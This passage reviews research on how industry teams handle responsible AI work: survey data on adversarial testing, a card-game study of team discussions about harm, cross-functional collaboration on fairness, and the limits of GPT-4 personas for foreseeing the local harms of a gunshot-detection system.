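The odds that a respondent did adversarial testing were about 14.4 times as high if their company had a policy on generative AI. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 3% of people did it at companies without a policy, the odds would be 3 to 97. Multiplying by 14.4 gives 43 to 97, or 31%, which is about ten times as likely. The policies may not have caused the difference, since companies that already do such testing may also be the ones that write policies.

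None of the practices in the survey involves consulting people outside the company or estimating a product's effect on them, so a product manager could follow them all without considering the people in the neighbourhood with the microphones. The interviewers had prompts about the environment and jobs, but the article reports no answers on either.

Some disagreements are hard to settle because reducing the harm makes the product less useful. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed often made AI agents safer by limiting their autonomy, even though customers wanted agents for that autonomy. A designer who asks for human approval at every step may be right about the risk, but the product manager would then have to sell a less autonomous agent.

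### Teams with a history

Colleagues who have to keep working together risk more by arguing than the strangers in the AI LEGO study did. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied 16 people in four existing groups, three company teams and one group of activists. Each group spent 90 minutes playing a card game in which players imagine how a technology could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one player about how the game compared with their usual discussions of AI ethics.

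Three company employees had noticed external effects and had learned when to keep quiet about them. One said the group had thought about "society at large" during the game, whereas discussions at work dealt with measurable harm to users. Another described colleagues who did not want to hear about the climate impact of language models because the company had told them to use the models. The third discussed privacy and fairness with the whole team but job losses with only some of them.

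Professional status affected who spoke up. A woman without an engineering background described doubting herself when an engineer seemed mistaken: "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". Adding her to a team of engineers does little good if she reasons like this in every meeting. The engineer's seniority and gender may also have mattered, and the study can't separate their effects from that of his profession.

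The presence of managers could also discourage players from raising harms. One player would not have brought up the exploitation of workers with managers in the room. In the only team that played with its manager, the others said they could speak freely, though people seldom tell researchers that they fear their manager.

The game helped people find out which colleagues shared their concerns, but Widder and colleagues doubt that it would change products. Players spoke openly because what they said had no consequences. One player said that people in earlier training had discussed imaginary products freely but became defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own products. AI LEGO's reviewers also discussed products that nobody in the study was going to build, so they may have listed harms more freely than they would at work.

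### What one profession can pass on to another

Mixed teams make the most sense if each profession knows something that the others need. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) reports interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners, who described knowledge divided in this way. Data scientists and machine learning engineers tended to judge a model by its output. Designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns but had trouble turning them into tests.

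Some practitioners had found ways to share what they knew. A data scientist in healthcare worked with UX researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations, and said it made data scientists more aware of how a model could hurt its users. A UX practitioner wrote a guide for several AI teams that listed both the people who used the company's system and the non-users it might affect. Two data scientists at the same workshop thought material like this was extremely valuable, though they were asked about it in front of the guide's author. The idea is easy to copy, and engineers can keep using such a list when no designer is available.

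Teams also lose knowledge when people from different professions explain things to each other. Deng and colleagues found in their review that technical staff often lack the training to explain the results of a fairness test to designers and managers. Designers, lawyers and ethicists struggle to convert principles into instructions that an engineer can follow. If a designer has ten concerns about the gunshot detector, and eight in ten get through each time one person explains them to another, about six will reach the developer when she goes through the product manager. AI LEGO improves the handover from developers to reviewers, but Wu and colleagues leave communication from reviewers back to developers for future research.

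Talking to the developer directly would save one of those steps, and AI may save more. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) cites research in which designers build prototypes in code while engineers use AI to draft text and layouts. A designer who can build her own version of a feature has less to explain. But if engineers and designers do the same work, they may start to notice the same things, and a team would then gain less from having both.

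A company that wants a mixed team may not have the people for it. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI work has too few designers and policy staff, and that the people who do it often have insecure jobs. A designer on a temporary contract is in a weak position to insist on another month of tests. Deng and colleagues also found reports of too little company support for this work in more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed.

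### Harms that nobody on the team can see

A developer, a product manager and a designer may have good intentions, equal power and perfect communication and still not know what happens on the street where the city puts its microphones to detect gunfire, because none of their professions teaches it. Someone who lives there might know that a garage on the corner makes a noise like gunfire most afternoons, and that armed police arriving each time would frighten the children at the school opposite.

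Personas are a weak substitute for that neighbour. Two designers in the AI LEGO study doubted that the simulated people were realistic. Wu and colleagues agree that GPT-4 may repeat common assumptions and is unlikely to reveal problems people know about only from experience. They intend the personas as a starting point, not a replacement for talking to real people. A persona might still prompt a reviewer to ask who lives near the microphones, but the team would then have to meet those people before the developer's plan is final.
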